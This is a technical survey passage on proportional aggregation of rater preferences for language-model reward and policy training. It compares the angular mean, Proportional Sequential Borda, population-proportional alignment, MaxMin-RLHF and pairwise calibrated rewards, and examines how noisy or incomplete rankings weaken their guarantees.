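### What the guarantee requires

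The theorem requires spherically symmetric items, meaning that no direction in feature space is more common than any other. Baharav and colleagues suggest that independent features recorded as population percentiles would qualify. Such features meet the requirement only roughly, because they fill a cube evenly and a cube extends further towards its corners than towards its faces.

Peters's emoji example violates the condition completely. If the two answers to every prompt differ only in emojis, the sign of one weight determines every comparison, so no fixed linear score can choose emojis on 40% of prompts. The angular mean in the example above would choose the plain answer every time, because its weight on plainness is positive. In tests on real voters' vectors, Baharav and colleagues concentrated the items along one of several directions, and the angular mean stayed proportional under less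 extreme but still substantial departures from symmetry.

**Single batches.** An average over many prompts can hide prompts on which a type gets nothing. If five answers lie almost on a line in feature space, two opposed types rank them in exactly reverse order, and every linear scoring function must produce one of those two orders (ties aside). A type entitled to four of the ten pairs then gets either all ten or none. Baharav and colleagues define a stricter score, which takes the worst-off type within each batch before averaging over batches. They prove that for every batch size of three or more, there are types with whole-number entitlements for which no fixed linear rule reaches a score of 1. PSB always reaches it when entitlements are whole numbers, because it can adjust the order to each batch.

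The gap between the long-run score and this stricter one shrinks as batches grow. With *n* types, of which the smallest has weight *α*_min, the gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}} \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2 \lfloor m/2 \rfloor}}$$

Halving this bound takes about four times as many answers. For two types split 60 to 40, the bound is about 0.74 with nine answers and 0.21 with 100. It is therefore weak for the number of answers that raters can rank by hand. A second version of the bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of types, so it is more useful when there are many types but few features.

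**Individual vectors.** The method also needs each rater's preferences, which ordinary reward training never estimates. They can be estimated with the approach in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, where Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) train a network on comparisons labelled with each user's identity to get shared features and a vector for each user. They can then estimate a new user's vector from 10 to 20 comparisons, choosing each one to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible.

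Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a similar model and analyse how to collect the data. With a fixed set of raters, their error bound never falls to zero, however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a newly drawn rater. But one comparison is far too little to estimate a rater's vector, so developers who want the angular mean have to divide their comparisons between finding good features and estimating individual raters' vectors.

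Another difficulty is that the angles between learned vectors are partly arbitrary. Shenfeld and colleagues note that the same preferences fit many combinations of features and user vectors. Suppose two types have weights of (1, 1) and (−1, 1) on two features, which puts them 90 degrees apart. If developers record the second feature in units a tenth the size, its values grow tenfold and its weights shrink to 0.1. Both types still rank the answers as before, but their vectors are now about 169 degrees apart, and the angular mean gives a different ranking. The theorem applies when the features are scaled so that the answers spread out evenly in all directions, and developers would have to rescale them that way before measuring any angles.

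Both papers estimate individual vectors to give each user their own reward model. Barreto and colleagues describe a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Choosing the majority's answer leaves 49% unhappy every time, while sampling in proportion leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. They consider both unsatisfactory and prefer to adapt the reward to the user. Pooling is easier to defend when people must share one outcome, such as which patient receives a kidney.

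The theorem currently covers only linear scoring functions, so it applies to a reward model's final weights but not to the training of the network beneath them. Baharav and colleagues leave non-linear functions to future work, as do Nasipuri and colleagues for their own method, which reduces violations of the unanimity and majority requirements.

### Tests on three datasets

Baharav and colleagues compared five rules using vectors fitted to people's real choices. The food-rescue data came from 19 people choosing which organisation should receive a donation, and the kidney data from 404 people choosing between hypothetical patients. For the Moral Machine, they fitted one vector to each of 137 countries. Every voter had equal weight. The rules ranked 2,000 batches of ten artificial items, drawn evenly from all directions.

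On the original data, all five rules did about equally well. The worst-off voter agreed with the outcome on about 58% of pairs in the food-rescue data, 33% in the kidney data and 81% in the Moral Machine data. The voters' vectors were only 62, 57 and 21 degrees apart on average, respectively, and the two means were never much more than one degree apart. Baharav and colleagues also prove that the two means must be close when voters are similar. For example, if all the vectors lie within 20 degrees of some common direction, the means are at most about 3.4 degrees apart.

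To create more disagreement, they kept only the two features in each dataset that spread the voters' angles most widely. For the kidney data, these were a patient's past alcoholism and criminal record. The table gives the worst-off voter's agreement as a multiple of the entitlement, with the percentage of pairs in brackets. The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total straight-line distance to the voters' vectors.

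| Rule | Food rescue | Kidney | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.9 (10%) | 0.3 (0.07%) | 0.4 (0.3%) |
| Geometric median | 0.7 (4%) | 4.5 (1.1%) | 0.9 (0.7%) |
| Angular mean | 2.8 (15%) | 3.3 (0.8%) | 1.9 (1.4%) |
| Borda | 1.7 (9%) | 11 (2.7%) | 4.5 (3.3%) |
| PSB | 5.7 (30%) | 76 (19%) | 30 (22%) |

Only the angular mean is guaranteed to meet the entitlement here. PSB's guarantee rounds down to whole pairs, so out of 45 pairs it guarantees two to a food-rescue voter and none to a voter in the other two datasets. Even when the entitlement is met, it can mean little for one person among hundreds. A kidney voter is entitled to 1/404 of the pairs, or about 0.25%. The angular mean gives the worst-off voter more than three times that, yet still overrules this voter on 99% of pairs. Like-minded voters are entitled to a larger share together only if their vectors are identical,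 since the theorem treats slightly different vectors as separate types.

The angular mean is not always the best fixed linear rule. The geometric median beat it on the kidney data. When Baharav and colleagues drew the voters' weights at random, the arithmetic mean scored 2.4 on the two-feature Moral Machine data and the angular mean scored 1.5. The theorem guarantees every voter a minimum, but minimising squared angles does not necessarily help the worst-off voter as much as possible.

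The angular mean's results worsened more on some datasets than on others when it was judged on single batches. With ten items per batch, its stricter per-batch score was 2.6 on the food-rescue data, 2.1 on the kidney data and 1.0 on the Moral Machine data.

The hardest test used random subsets of voters from the two-feature data, keeping only those in which the angles between voters varied widely, which left a few sharply separated clusters. As the subsets grew, the scores of the angular mean and PSB rose roughly in line with the number of voters. An individual's entitlement shrinks at the same rate, so the worst-off voter kept a roughly constant percentage of the pairs. The scores of the arithmetic mean, the geometric median and Borda stayed near 1 and often fell below it, so the worst-off voter's percentage kept shrinking under those rules.

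Borda beat the angular mean on the full two-feature kidney and Moral Machine data, but it does worse here because of how it measures distance. In a large batch of items spread evenly round a circle, the share of other items that a voter ranks below a given item falls linearly with that item's angle from the voter's vector. Borda therefore ranks items by their average unsquared angle from the voters. Between two nearly opposite clusters of voters, moving an item one degree closer to one cluster usually moves it one degree further from the other, so the larger cluster wins most disputes. For the two types 170 degrees apart, Borda agrees with the 40% minority on only about 15% of pairs in a large batch, slightly fewer than the arithmetic mean does. When voters are spread more evenly round the circle, their angles offset one another less exactly, so Borda can find more compromises in each batch.

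## Proportionality in the model's answers instead of the reward

A proportional reward does not guarantee proportional answers. When two groups are exactly opposed, Proportional Sequential Borda still ranks the larger group's favourite first, so a policy trained hard on that ranking writes only that answer, and users never see the ranking itself. Halpern and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model matters only to the extent that optimising it produces a policy that fits people's judgements, and that a reward with good aggregation properties may not produce one.

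*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats the policy as the outcome of a vote. For each prompt, a voting rule turns the raters' preferences into a probability for every possible answer, and developers fine-tune the model towards those probabilities. One such rule, the maximal lottery, picks probabilities such that, on average, raters like an answer drawn from them at least as much as one drawn from any other lottery. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a policy towards this target. The maximal lottery mixes several answers when majority preferences form a cycle. But if one answer beats every other head-to-head (a Condorcet winner), the lottery always picks it, even if a minority such as the emoji lovers prefers a different answer.

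Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, put the proportionality requirement on the probabilities directly. They group raters by their favourite answer. If a share *w_k* of the raters ranks answer *y_k* first, population-proportional alignment (PPA) of strength *α* requires

$$\pi(y_k) \;\geq\; \alpha\, w_k \quad \text{for every answer } y_k$$

At *α* = 1, each favourite gets exactly its group's share, because the probabilities and the shares both add up to one. At *α* = 0.5, each gets at least half its share. Kim and colleagues prove that neither the maximal lottery nor standard training without a penalty for drifting can guarantee any *α* above zero.

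Drawing a rater at random and giving that rater's favourite answer achieves *α* = 1. But to do this, developers must know how many raters favour each answer, which they often can't work out from pairwise comparisons.

### Why comparisons hide the shares

Kim and colleagues give two populations that produce identical comparison data.

| Population | Rankings | Favourites (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| First | ⅓ A, B, C; ⅓ B, A, C; ⅓ C, A, B | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
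| Second | ⅔ A, B, C; ⅓ C, B, A | ⅔, 0, ⅓ |

In both populations, two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. A method that uses only these percentages must produce the same policy for both, even though a third of the first population ranks B first and nobody in the second does.

The worst case is when every pair of *M* answers splits the raters evenly. Any policy gives some answer a probability of at most 1/*M*. That answer could be the favourite of half the raters and the last choice of the other half, with the raters evenly split on every other pair. Its supporters would then get at most 1/*M* of the probability when their share is 1/2, a ratio of 2/*M*. So no method that relies on pairwise percentages can guarantee every group more than 2/*M* of its entitlement, which is 20% with ten answers.

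Developers can avoid this limit by collecting different data. Full rankings show each rater's favourite directly. Halpern and colleagues also describe models in which preferences depend on an answer's features. In these models, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of rater types, but one is not.

### Setting probabilities from upper bounds

Kim and colleagues stay with pairwise data and calculate how large each group could be. Everyone whose favourite is *y_i* prefers it to every rival, so the group can't be larger than the share of raters who choose *y_i* in its worst comparison:

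$$w_i \;\leq\; u_i = \min_{y \neq y_i} P(y_i \succ y), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

The second formula sets the policy's probabilities in proportion to these bounds. Suppose 50% of raters rank three answers A > B > C, 30% rank them B > A > C, and 20% rank them C > A > B.

| Answer | Share ranking it first | Worst pairwise result | Probability | Probability under Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
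| A | 0.5 | 0.7 (against B) | 0.583 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 (against A) | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 (against A or B) | 0.167 | 0 |

A gets more than its share because the raters who like C best still prefer A to B. B and C each get five sixths of theirs. In general, every group gets at least its share divided by the sum of the bounds, and that sum is 1.2 in this example. Developers can compute this guarantee from the comparisons without knowing the groups.

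For the two populations with identical data, the method gives A half of the answers and B and C a quarter each. Every group gets at least 75% of its share in both populations, but in the second, a quarter of the answers are nobody's favourite.

The method also gives the best possible general guarantee. The bounds of any two answers add up to at most 1, because no rater can prefer each answer to the other. All *M* bounds therefore add up to at most *M*/2, which guarantees every group at least 2/*M* of its share. With only two answers, the method matches the shares exactly, so the emoji lovers get 40%.

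Near-copies can make the model's answers less proportional. Suppose developers sample one plain answer and two almost identical answers with emojis, and raters split evenly between the copies. The bounds are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so 57% of the model's answers contain emojis, although only 40% of raters want them. Halpern and colleagues warn that sampled answers often include near-copies, because a language model tends to word the same few answers in many ways. Exact copies do not affect the maximal lottery.

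### What a group can gain by lying

Kim and colleagues add a second requirement, population-bounded manipulability. If a group with share *w* misreports its rankings while everyone else's stay the same, the probability of its favourite may not exceed *γ*₁*w* + *γ*₂, where *γ*₁ > 0 and *γ*₁ + *γ*₂ = 1. Only a group that contains every rater can then make its favourite certain.

Borda fails this test. In Kim and colleagues' example, 30% of raters rank three answers A > B > C, 45% rank them B > A > C, and 25% rank them C > A > B. Borda picks A. If the 45% falsely report B > C > A, Borda picks B, so a group with less than half the weight raises the probability of its favorite answer from 0% to 100%. Under the proportional method, the same lie raises B's probability from 36% to 45%, which is the group's share of the raters.

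The general bound for their method is (1 + *w*)/2, or 72.5% for this group. A tighter bound, *u*/(*u* + 1 − *w*), depends on how much support the group's favourite has from other raters in its worst comparison. B has no such support, so its tighter bound is 45%, which the lie reaches. Raters therefore still have a reason to misreport their lower choices, but they have no reason to hide their favourite.

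### The conflict with majority rule

No policy can satisfy PPA and also always choose the Condorcet winner, even when there are only two answers. If 60% of raters prefer the plain answer and 40% prefer the one with emoji, majority rule requires the policy to write the plain answer every time, so the emoji answer has a probability of zero.

Developers can choose a point in between. Kim and colleagues multiply each bound *u* by *e^(λu)* (they write *β* for *λ*) before converting the bounds to probabilities. At *λ* = 0, this is the proportional method. As *λ* grows, the policy concentrates on the answer with the highest bound. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is that answer, because its bound is above one half and all the others are below. In the example with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a *λ* of 5 raises A's probability to 92% and leaves C with 2%.

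### Tests on films and a language model

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In each of 50 runs, they sampled 100,000 pairwise comparisons and computed a policy for recommending one film. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on simulated preferences. One dataset had ten questions about favourite colours, ten possible answers and 1,000 artificial raters. Two others used 52,000 general prompts and two groups, which held 80% and 20% of the weight. GPT-4.1 wrote one answer to each prompt for each group. The groups wanted answers for schoolchildren or for PhD students in one dataset, and friendly or unfriendly answers in the other.

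The table compares the proportional method at *λ* = 0 with standard training on the films and with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the rest. DPO trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The win rate is the chance that a random rater prefers the policy's choice to a randomly chosen film or to the original model's answer.

| Test | Proportional method: win rate | Proportional method: *α* | Comparison method: win rate | Comparison method: *α* |
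|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.599 | 0.487 | 0.778 | 0 |
| Colours | 0.616 | 0.088 | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | 0.761 | 0.143 | 0.770 | 0.132 |
| Style | 0.840 | 0.501 | 0.848 | 0.379 |

On the films, the proportional policy kept only about a third of standard training's advantage over a random film, which wins half the time by definition. NLHF did about as well as standard training, with a win rate of 0.771 and an *α* of 0. An *α* of 0.487 is also less impressive than it looks, because recommending films at random would score 0.5 if no film were the favourite of more than 10% of the raters. However, the proportional method sharply reduced the gain from lying. On average, a group that misreported raised its favourite's probability by 0.061 under standard training, 0.012 under NLHF and 0.0009 under the proportional method with *λ* = 1.

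The language-model results fall well short of the theory. With ten colours, the formula guarantees an *α* of at least 0.2, but the trained model reached 0.088. With two kinds of answer, the formula would match the groups' shares exactly, but the trained models reached an *α* of 0.143 for expertise and 0.501 for style. If the smaller group was the underrepresented one, as the high win rates suggest, about 3% of answers were PhD-level and about 10% were unfriendly, when both should have been 20%. DPO did almost as well on expertise and somewhat worse on style.

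The training method may explain part of the gap. It first trains a model to find the rival against which each answer does worst, then fits the policy to the resulting bounds. Both steps penalize drifting from the original model. Kim and colleagues also point to noise in the measurement, since GPT-4.1 judged which group each answer suited. They regard measuring proportionality in language models as an open problem.

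### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, also judge the policy by what it gives each group, but they aim to help whichever group does worst. Their method learns a separate reward *r_u* for each group *u* and chooses the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]$$

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The groups don't need labels. The method assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains that rater's choices, refits the models on their assigned raters, and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains the policy in steps, each time improving the reward of the group that is currently worst off. Developers must know which comparisons came from the same rater and decide how many groups to look for.

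Group size does not appear in the objective. If two opposed groups each value their preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0, the best policy splits its answers evenly, whether the emoji lovers are 40% of the raters or 1%. The result also depends on how developers put the groups' rewards on a common scale. Adding a constant to one group's reward can change which group counts as worst off, even though it changes none of that group's preferences and Bradley–Terry training can't determine the constant.

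Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups. As the ratio between the groups rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's preferences fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model and compared its answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. For one pair of groups, the policy trained on a single reward at 10:1 beat the original model in 55% of comparisons by the larger group's standard and 45% by the smaller group's. The max-min policy beat it in 57.5% and 60%, respectively.

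Those last two figures add up to well over 100%, which means the max-min policy found improvements that both groups liked. If the groups had wanted exactly opposite things, every win for one would have been a loss for the other, and the figures would have added up to 100%. Both groups could also be satisfied in a smaller experiment with GPT-2, where the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, since a review can be both. These tests show that a single reward can miss such compromises, but they don't cover cases where the groups must divide the answers between them.

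### Keeping several rewards

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with a small weighted set of reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score the first answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. For the emoji dispute, a function that favors answers without emojis, with weight 0.6, and an opposite one with weight 0.4 would be enough. Developers then train a separate policy on each function. If they pick a policy at random for each request, using the weights as probabilities, 40% of answers contain emojis.

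When each policy has its own reward, strong optimisation no longer eliminates the minority's share. It makes each policy follow its reward more closely, which brings the mixture of policies closer to the raters' split.

The set can be small. If we draw *k* raters at random and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/*k*, the expected squared error for a pair of answers is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, where *p* is the share of all raters who prefer one answer to the other. This is at most 1/(4*k*), so 25 functions are enough for an average squared error of 0.01, a typical miss of about ten percentage points. This proves that a small set exists, but developers don't have the raters' true reward functions to draw from. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt.

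Halpern and colleagues instead train reward models one after another, fitting the first to the raters' vote shares and each later one to the remaining error. They need to know only how the votes split, not who made each comparison. They trained up to eight models on each of four datasets, three with human judgements and one with scores from other models. Two to four reward models had a lower calibration error than any single deterministic reward could achieve, and the improvement tapered off at around six. That is a low bar, because a deterministic reward treats each pair as a 100 to 0 split, so its squared error on a 60 to 40 pair is 0.16 even when it picks the majority's answer.

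The set could also include extreme views, but Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove reward functions that disagree with the population much more than the best one does, with a limited loss of calibration. A small minority can look extreme by this test. If two groups are exactly opposed and split 90 to 10, the minority's function disagrees with a random rater 90% of the time and the majority's 10%, so any cutoff below nine times the lowest disagreement removes the minority's function.

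Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee PPA either. Kim and colleagues' two populations produce the same comparison data. One set calibrated to that data makes B the top answer a third of the time, and another never does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that representing first choices would take richer data, such as full rankings.

With full rankings, *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* provides that guarantee. Its method produces *k* output rankings, each of which could become a reward. An answer that at least *t*/*k* of the raters place first can always come first in at least *t* of the outputs, and the same holds for the top two places, the top three and so on. With ten outputs, the emoji lovers' favourite comes first in four. A fast algorithm finds such a set of rankings. It is sometimes impossible for the outputs to match, rounded down, the share of raters who prefer one answer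 to another for every pair, but the simplest counterexample in the paper has 24 answers. For four raters and two outputs, an exhaustive search found no failures with up to seven answers.

### One user, one answer

Barreto and colleagues object that sampling in proportion gives each user a single answer, which is often the wrong one. This objection applies to all these lotteries. Suppose users split 60 to 40 like the raters and the model doesn't know who is asking. A proportional lottery then gives a user the style they prefer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, compared with 60% if the model always writes the plain answer.

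A lottery can also pass over a compromise. In Micha and Kizilkaya's example, where *x* is the second choice of all four equal groups, exact PPA never selects *x* because nobody ranks it first. Kim and colleagues' method cannot identify first choices, which helps the compromise here. It would give *x* a probability of 43% and each favourite 14%, since *x* beats every favourite by three to one.

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) defends lotteries with an example in which three raters rank three options, and each option is ranked first by one rater, second by another and third by the remaining one. Any fixed choice would arbitrarily favour one of three equally represented groups, while equal probabilities treat them alike. This argument is persuasive for ties. In a 60 to 40 dispute, however, choosing the majority's option is not arbitrary, and the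 maximal lottery that the paper recommends also selects that option every time.

A lottery makes more sense for people who care about averages. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) considers developers who divide requests between versions of a model, and stakeholders who judge the result by its average rate of refusals or harmful replies. If half the requests go to a version that refuses 10% of them and half to one that refuses 2%, the overall refusal rate is 6%. A business customer may care only about that figure. But even one stakeholder's demands can be too strict for any mixture to meet.

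Some questions allow one answer to represent everyone. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several policies' answers together or combining them into one statement. *WARP* (2026), which concerns summaries of public opinion, tested whether an answer's emphasis matched the population's views. An answer that gives a 10% minority more space than a 70% majority is misleading by that standard. When judges instead rewarded answers for covering as many views as possible, extra space for the minority raised an answer's score, and the method that matched population shares had a smaller advantage. Either approach can work for a question about a disputed public policy, where an answer can describe several positions, but neither helps when people disagree about whether the answer itself should contain an emoji.

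## Whether the guarantees survive noisy and missing rankings

All of these guarantees apply to the rankings in the developers' data, which can differ from raters' preferences because raters misread answers, click the wrong button and skip prompts. A guarantee is useful only if most of it also holds for the raters' real preferences.

### Errors in the data

Suppose a rule guarantees that its output agrees with a group's recorded ranking on at least a share *α* of the pairs, and the record is wrong on a share *δ* of them. Each wrong pair can remove at most one agreement, so the output agrees with the group's true ranking on at least *α* − *δ* of the pairs. With an error rate of 10%, a group guaranteed 40% agreement is left with a guarantee of 30%, and a group guaranteed 10% is left with none.

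PSB can reach this limit. Suppose there are five answers, with 90% of the weight on the ranking *a, b, c, d, e* and 10% on its reverse. With correct data, PSB returns *a, b, c, e, d*, which gives the smaller group the one pair it can claim, *e* over *d*. If the data instead record the smaller group's ranking as *d, e, c, b, a*, with one of the ten pairs wrong, *c* and *d* tie for third place. If the tie goes to *c*, the smaller group spends its whole budget on putting *d* above *e*. The output is then *a, b, c, d, e*, the reverse of the smaller group's true ranking.

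Random errors have a different effect. If an output truly agrees with a group on a share *a* of the pairs, and developers check this against fresh comparisons that are each wrong with probability *δ*, the agreement they measure averages

$$a(1-\delta) + (1-a)\delta$$

The measured agreement lies between the true agreement *a* and one half. With an error rate *δ* of 10%, a true agreement of 40% is measured as 42%, and 60% as 58%. A group with 10% of the annotators and no true agreement appears to have 10%, exactly its entitlement. Developers who know the error rate can correct for this by subtracting *δ* from the measured share and dividing by 1 − 2*δ*.

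The same formula converts agreement with the data into agreement with the true rankings, provided errors are equally common among the pairs a group won and the pairs it lost. A 10% group that gets 10% of the pairs in the data would then get 18% under its true rankings. But the condition fails when two groups are exactly opposed. Any wrong entry for the smaller group matches the larger group's entry, so the groups appear to agree on a pair they dispute, and the rule counts the result as a win for both.

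In the emoji example with ten raters and ten prompts, suppose a software fault reverses the four emoji lovers' votes on the last prompt. Under MES, the plain answer wins the first six prompts and the emoji answer wins the next three. On the last prompt, all ten raters appear to want the plain answer. The six opponents of emojis have no money left, so the emoji lovers pay for the plain answer with their last quarter of a unit each. They end with three wins instead of four, which is the worst-case loss for a 10% error rate. Four independent errors would almost never coincide like this, but a shared fault, or a single model that predicts the whole group's votes, can easily get all four wrong at once.

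### Errors in a scoring vector

When developers pool scoring vectors, the errors are angles. *The End Justifies the Mean* includes a bound for a vector that misses the angular mean by an angle *γ*, in radians. For a type with share *α* of the weight, agreement as a multiple of entitlement falls by at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{\pi\alpha}$$

An error of 18 degrees could remove the theorem's entire guarantee for a 10% type and a quarter of the guarantee for a 40% type. The guarantee again depends on *α* − *δ* instead of *α*, where *δ* is the angle divided by 180 degrees.

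The angle *γ* measures how far the pooled vector has moved, which can be much more than the error in any rater's vector. Suppose types with weights 0.6 and 0.4 have vectors 179 degrees apart in a plane. If developers misjudge the smaller type's vector by two degrees, so that it falls just past the point opposite the larger type's, the angular mean moves 143 degrees, to the other side of the larger type's vector, and the bound then guarantees the smaller type nothing.

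The theorem holds for whatever vectors the developers enter, so the angular mean always lies within (1 − *α*) · 180 degrees of a type's estimated vector. If that estimate is off by *η* degrees, the type's true agreement is at least *α* − *η*/180. In the example, the smaller type's agreement falls only from 40.3% to 39.2%, despite the jump. Errors in other types' vectors can move the mean, but they cannot push a type's agreement below this bound. All of this still requires items spread evenly in all directions.

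The bound on *γ* is more useful for comparing rules. In the original kidney data, the arithmetic mean was 1.18 degrees from the angular mean, so swapping one for the other could change any voter's agreement by at most 0.7 percentage points. *The End Justifies the Mean* leaves open how well rules can perform when they are built from noisier estimates of people's vectors.

### Groups that stop qualifying

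Small errors can also disqualify a group from a guarantee, even when the rule still treats the group well. Suppose 100 raters judge 100 prompts, each with a plain answer and an emoji answer, and 40 of the raters always want emojis. With perfect data, Weak EJR guarantees that at least one of the 40 approves 40 winners. If every rater independently errs on 5% of prompts, all 40 approve the emoji answer on only 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, of prompts. Weak EJR covers only groups that agree on every prompt, so it no longer applies to the 40 as a group. Almost certainly, no two of them agree on all 100 prompts either, so each is guaranteed only one approved winner.

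EJR and PJR also cover groups that agree on only some of the prompts, but 40% of 13 prompts is only five winners. PJR is very easy to meet with noisy data. If the plain answer won all 100 prompts, at least one emoji lover would appear to approve the winner on about 87 of them by mistake, so the group would count as well represented under PJR.

EJR is harder to satisfy by accident because it also applies to the most careful raters. About ten of the 40 make three errors or fewer. These ten agree on roughly 79 prompts, so EJR requires at least one of them to approve at least seven winners. If the plain answer always won, none of them would approve more than three.

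The errors barely change the outcome under MES. Assuming the other 60 raters make errors as often as the emoji lovers, 59 raters appear to want the plain answer on a typical prompt and 41 the emoji answer. The plain answer wins about 62 prompts before the raters who really want it run out of money. By then the emoji lovers have spent only about two of their 40 units on answers they approved by mistake, and they use the rest to win about 38 prompts. The formal guarantee, however, falls from 40 winners to one.

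Developers who know which raters belong to the same group can restore the guarantee by letting the group vote as a single rater, because a majority vote among 40 raters who each have a 5% error rate is almost never wrong.

With five answers, uPJR guarantees nothing to a ranking with less than 10% of the weight, so a group with 40% of the weight can lose its guarantee if errors split its raters evenly over five rankings. Suppose 60% of the weight is on *a, b, c, d, e*. The other raters all prefer *e, d, c, b, a*, but errors spread them evenly over that ranking and the four rankings that differ from it by one swap of neighbours. Each of these five rankings has 8% of the weight, and 8% of the ten pairs is 0.8, which rounds down to zero.

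sPJR, the version for groups of different rankings, does not help here either. It requires that at least four of the output's pairs each appear in some ranking in the group. The larger group's ranking meets this requirement, because each of its four neighbouring pairs appears in one of the mistaken rankings. Lederer's bound on average agreement under PSB guarantees the group an average of 0.81 pairs out of ten. The larger group's ranking would give it 0.8, so the bound only narrowly rules out that ranking as the output.

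Despite the errors, PSB still returns *a, e, b, d, c*, which agrees with the smaller group's true ranking on four pairs. The output doesn't change because PSB adds up Borda scores, which tolerate noise well, and because the four swaps fall in different places. The axioms are a poor guide to how the rule performs on data like these, so developers also need simulations with realistic errors.

### Which raters judged which prompts

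Tracking raters across prompts requires rater identities and several raters per prompt. Three open datasets show that developers rarely have both.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Can developers link judgements by the same rater? | Raters per prompt | What a rater provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | No | 1 | A choice between two answers |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | Yes | 1 | Scores for up to four answers |
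| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | Yes | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | The best of four answers |

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries and linked every rating to a detailed but pseudonymous profile of the participant. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people judged the same question only by chance. Those who asked "Does God exist?" included seven religious and seven irreligious participants, but they did not necessarily see the same answers.

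Zhang and colleagues describe Community Alignment, which they collected, as the first general preference dataset with overlapping raters. The older DICES dataset has several raters per conversation but covers only safety. Even in Community Alignment, the overlap is small. The median rater had 26 conversations, and raters wrote every prompt after the first in each conversation themselves, so the median rater judged at most 26 of the 2,582 shared prompts, or 1%. If developers assigned prompts at random, two such raters would have 0.26 prompts in common on average.

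None of the three datasets suits PSB. PRISM's scores convert into rankings, but only one person ranks each set of responses. Community Alignment has enough people per prompt, but they report only their first choice. MES could use those first choices as approvals.

PRISM's rankings are noisy too. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring answers on a slider adds measurement error, and they treated scores within five points of each other as ties when comparing models. When they drew samples of 100 participants, the results varied so much that the top ten of the 21 models were hard to tell apart.

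Small panels can also miss minorities altogether. If developers draw ten raters at random for each prompt, a 10% group has nobody on the panel for 35% of prompts, and no rule that pools one prompt at a time can give the group's views any weight on those prompts. A 40% group is absent for only 0.6% of prompts.

### Guarantees from partial votes

The best results on missing votes come from research on online consultations. On Polis, a platform that governments use, participants post short comments on an issue and vote on each other's. In a discussion of ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants posted 197 comments but voted on only about 11 each. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) asked how many votes it takes to choose *k* comments that satisfy justified representation.

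Approval rates alone are not enough to guarantee JR. Suppose the organisers will pick two comments, and half the voters approve only comment A while the other half approve only B and C. JR requires A, because half the voters agree on it and approve nothing else. But all three comments have 50% approval, so unless some voters have judged two of them, nothing distinguishes A from the others. Picking two at random leaves A out a third of the time. Similarly, pairwise percentages do not show how large each group is.

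With *m* comments, a plan that fixes in advance which comments each voter sees needs on the order of *m*² voters to guarantee JR even for *k* = 2. For some larger *k*, it needs at least on the order of *m*¹¹ voters, which is a 26-digit number for 197 comments.

Choosing the questions as votes arrive is far more efficient. Halpern and colleagues adapt the local search for PAV:

1. Start with any *k* comments.
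2. Show new voters those *k* comments together with a few others, and estimate how much each of the others would add to the PAV score.
3. Swap in the comment that would add most, removing the one whose loss costs least.
4. Repeat until no remaining comment would add enough to matter.

This satisfies EJR with high probability given on the order of *mk*⁶ log *k* log *m* voters. If groups must be larger by some fixed factor to be entitled to representation, *k*³ replaces *k*⁶. Both expressions omit large constants. To choose five of 197 comments with 95% confidence, when each voter judges 20, the full formula gives about 4.3 billion voters. Doubling the required group size reduces that to about 13 million.

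Much smaller numbers worked in simulations based on 13 real Polis discussions, with 87 to 1,000 voters who each judged 20 comments. A refined version that reuses old votes met a condition sufficient for EJR in 83% of cases and came within 25% of it in the rest. Picking the most approved comments failed the same test in 38% of cases, even with every vote available. Halpern and colleagues had to fill in the votes that the real participants never cast, and they left out comments that more than 60% of people approved.

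Wrong votes may take more queries to handle than missing ones. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler aim, giving as many voters as possible at least one chosen option they approve. When votes are missing and there are *m* options, about *m* well-chosen queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, get arbitrarily close to the best result that a fast algorithm can guarantee. When each response has a small chance of being wrong, reaching that result takes about *n* × *m* queries for *n* voters, one for every combination of voter and option. The paper's algorithms did better in tests than these worst cases suggest, including when votes were both incomplete and inaccurate.

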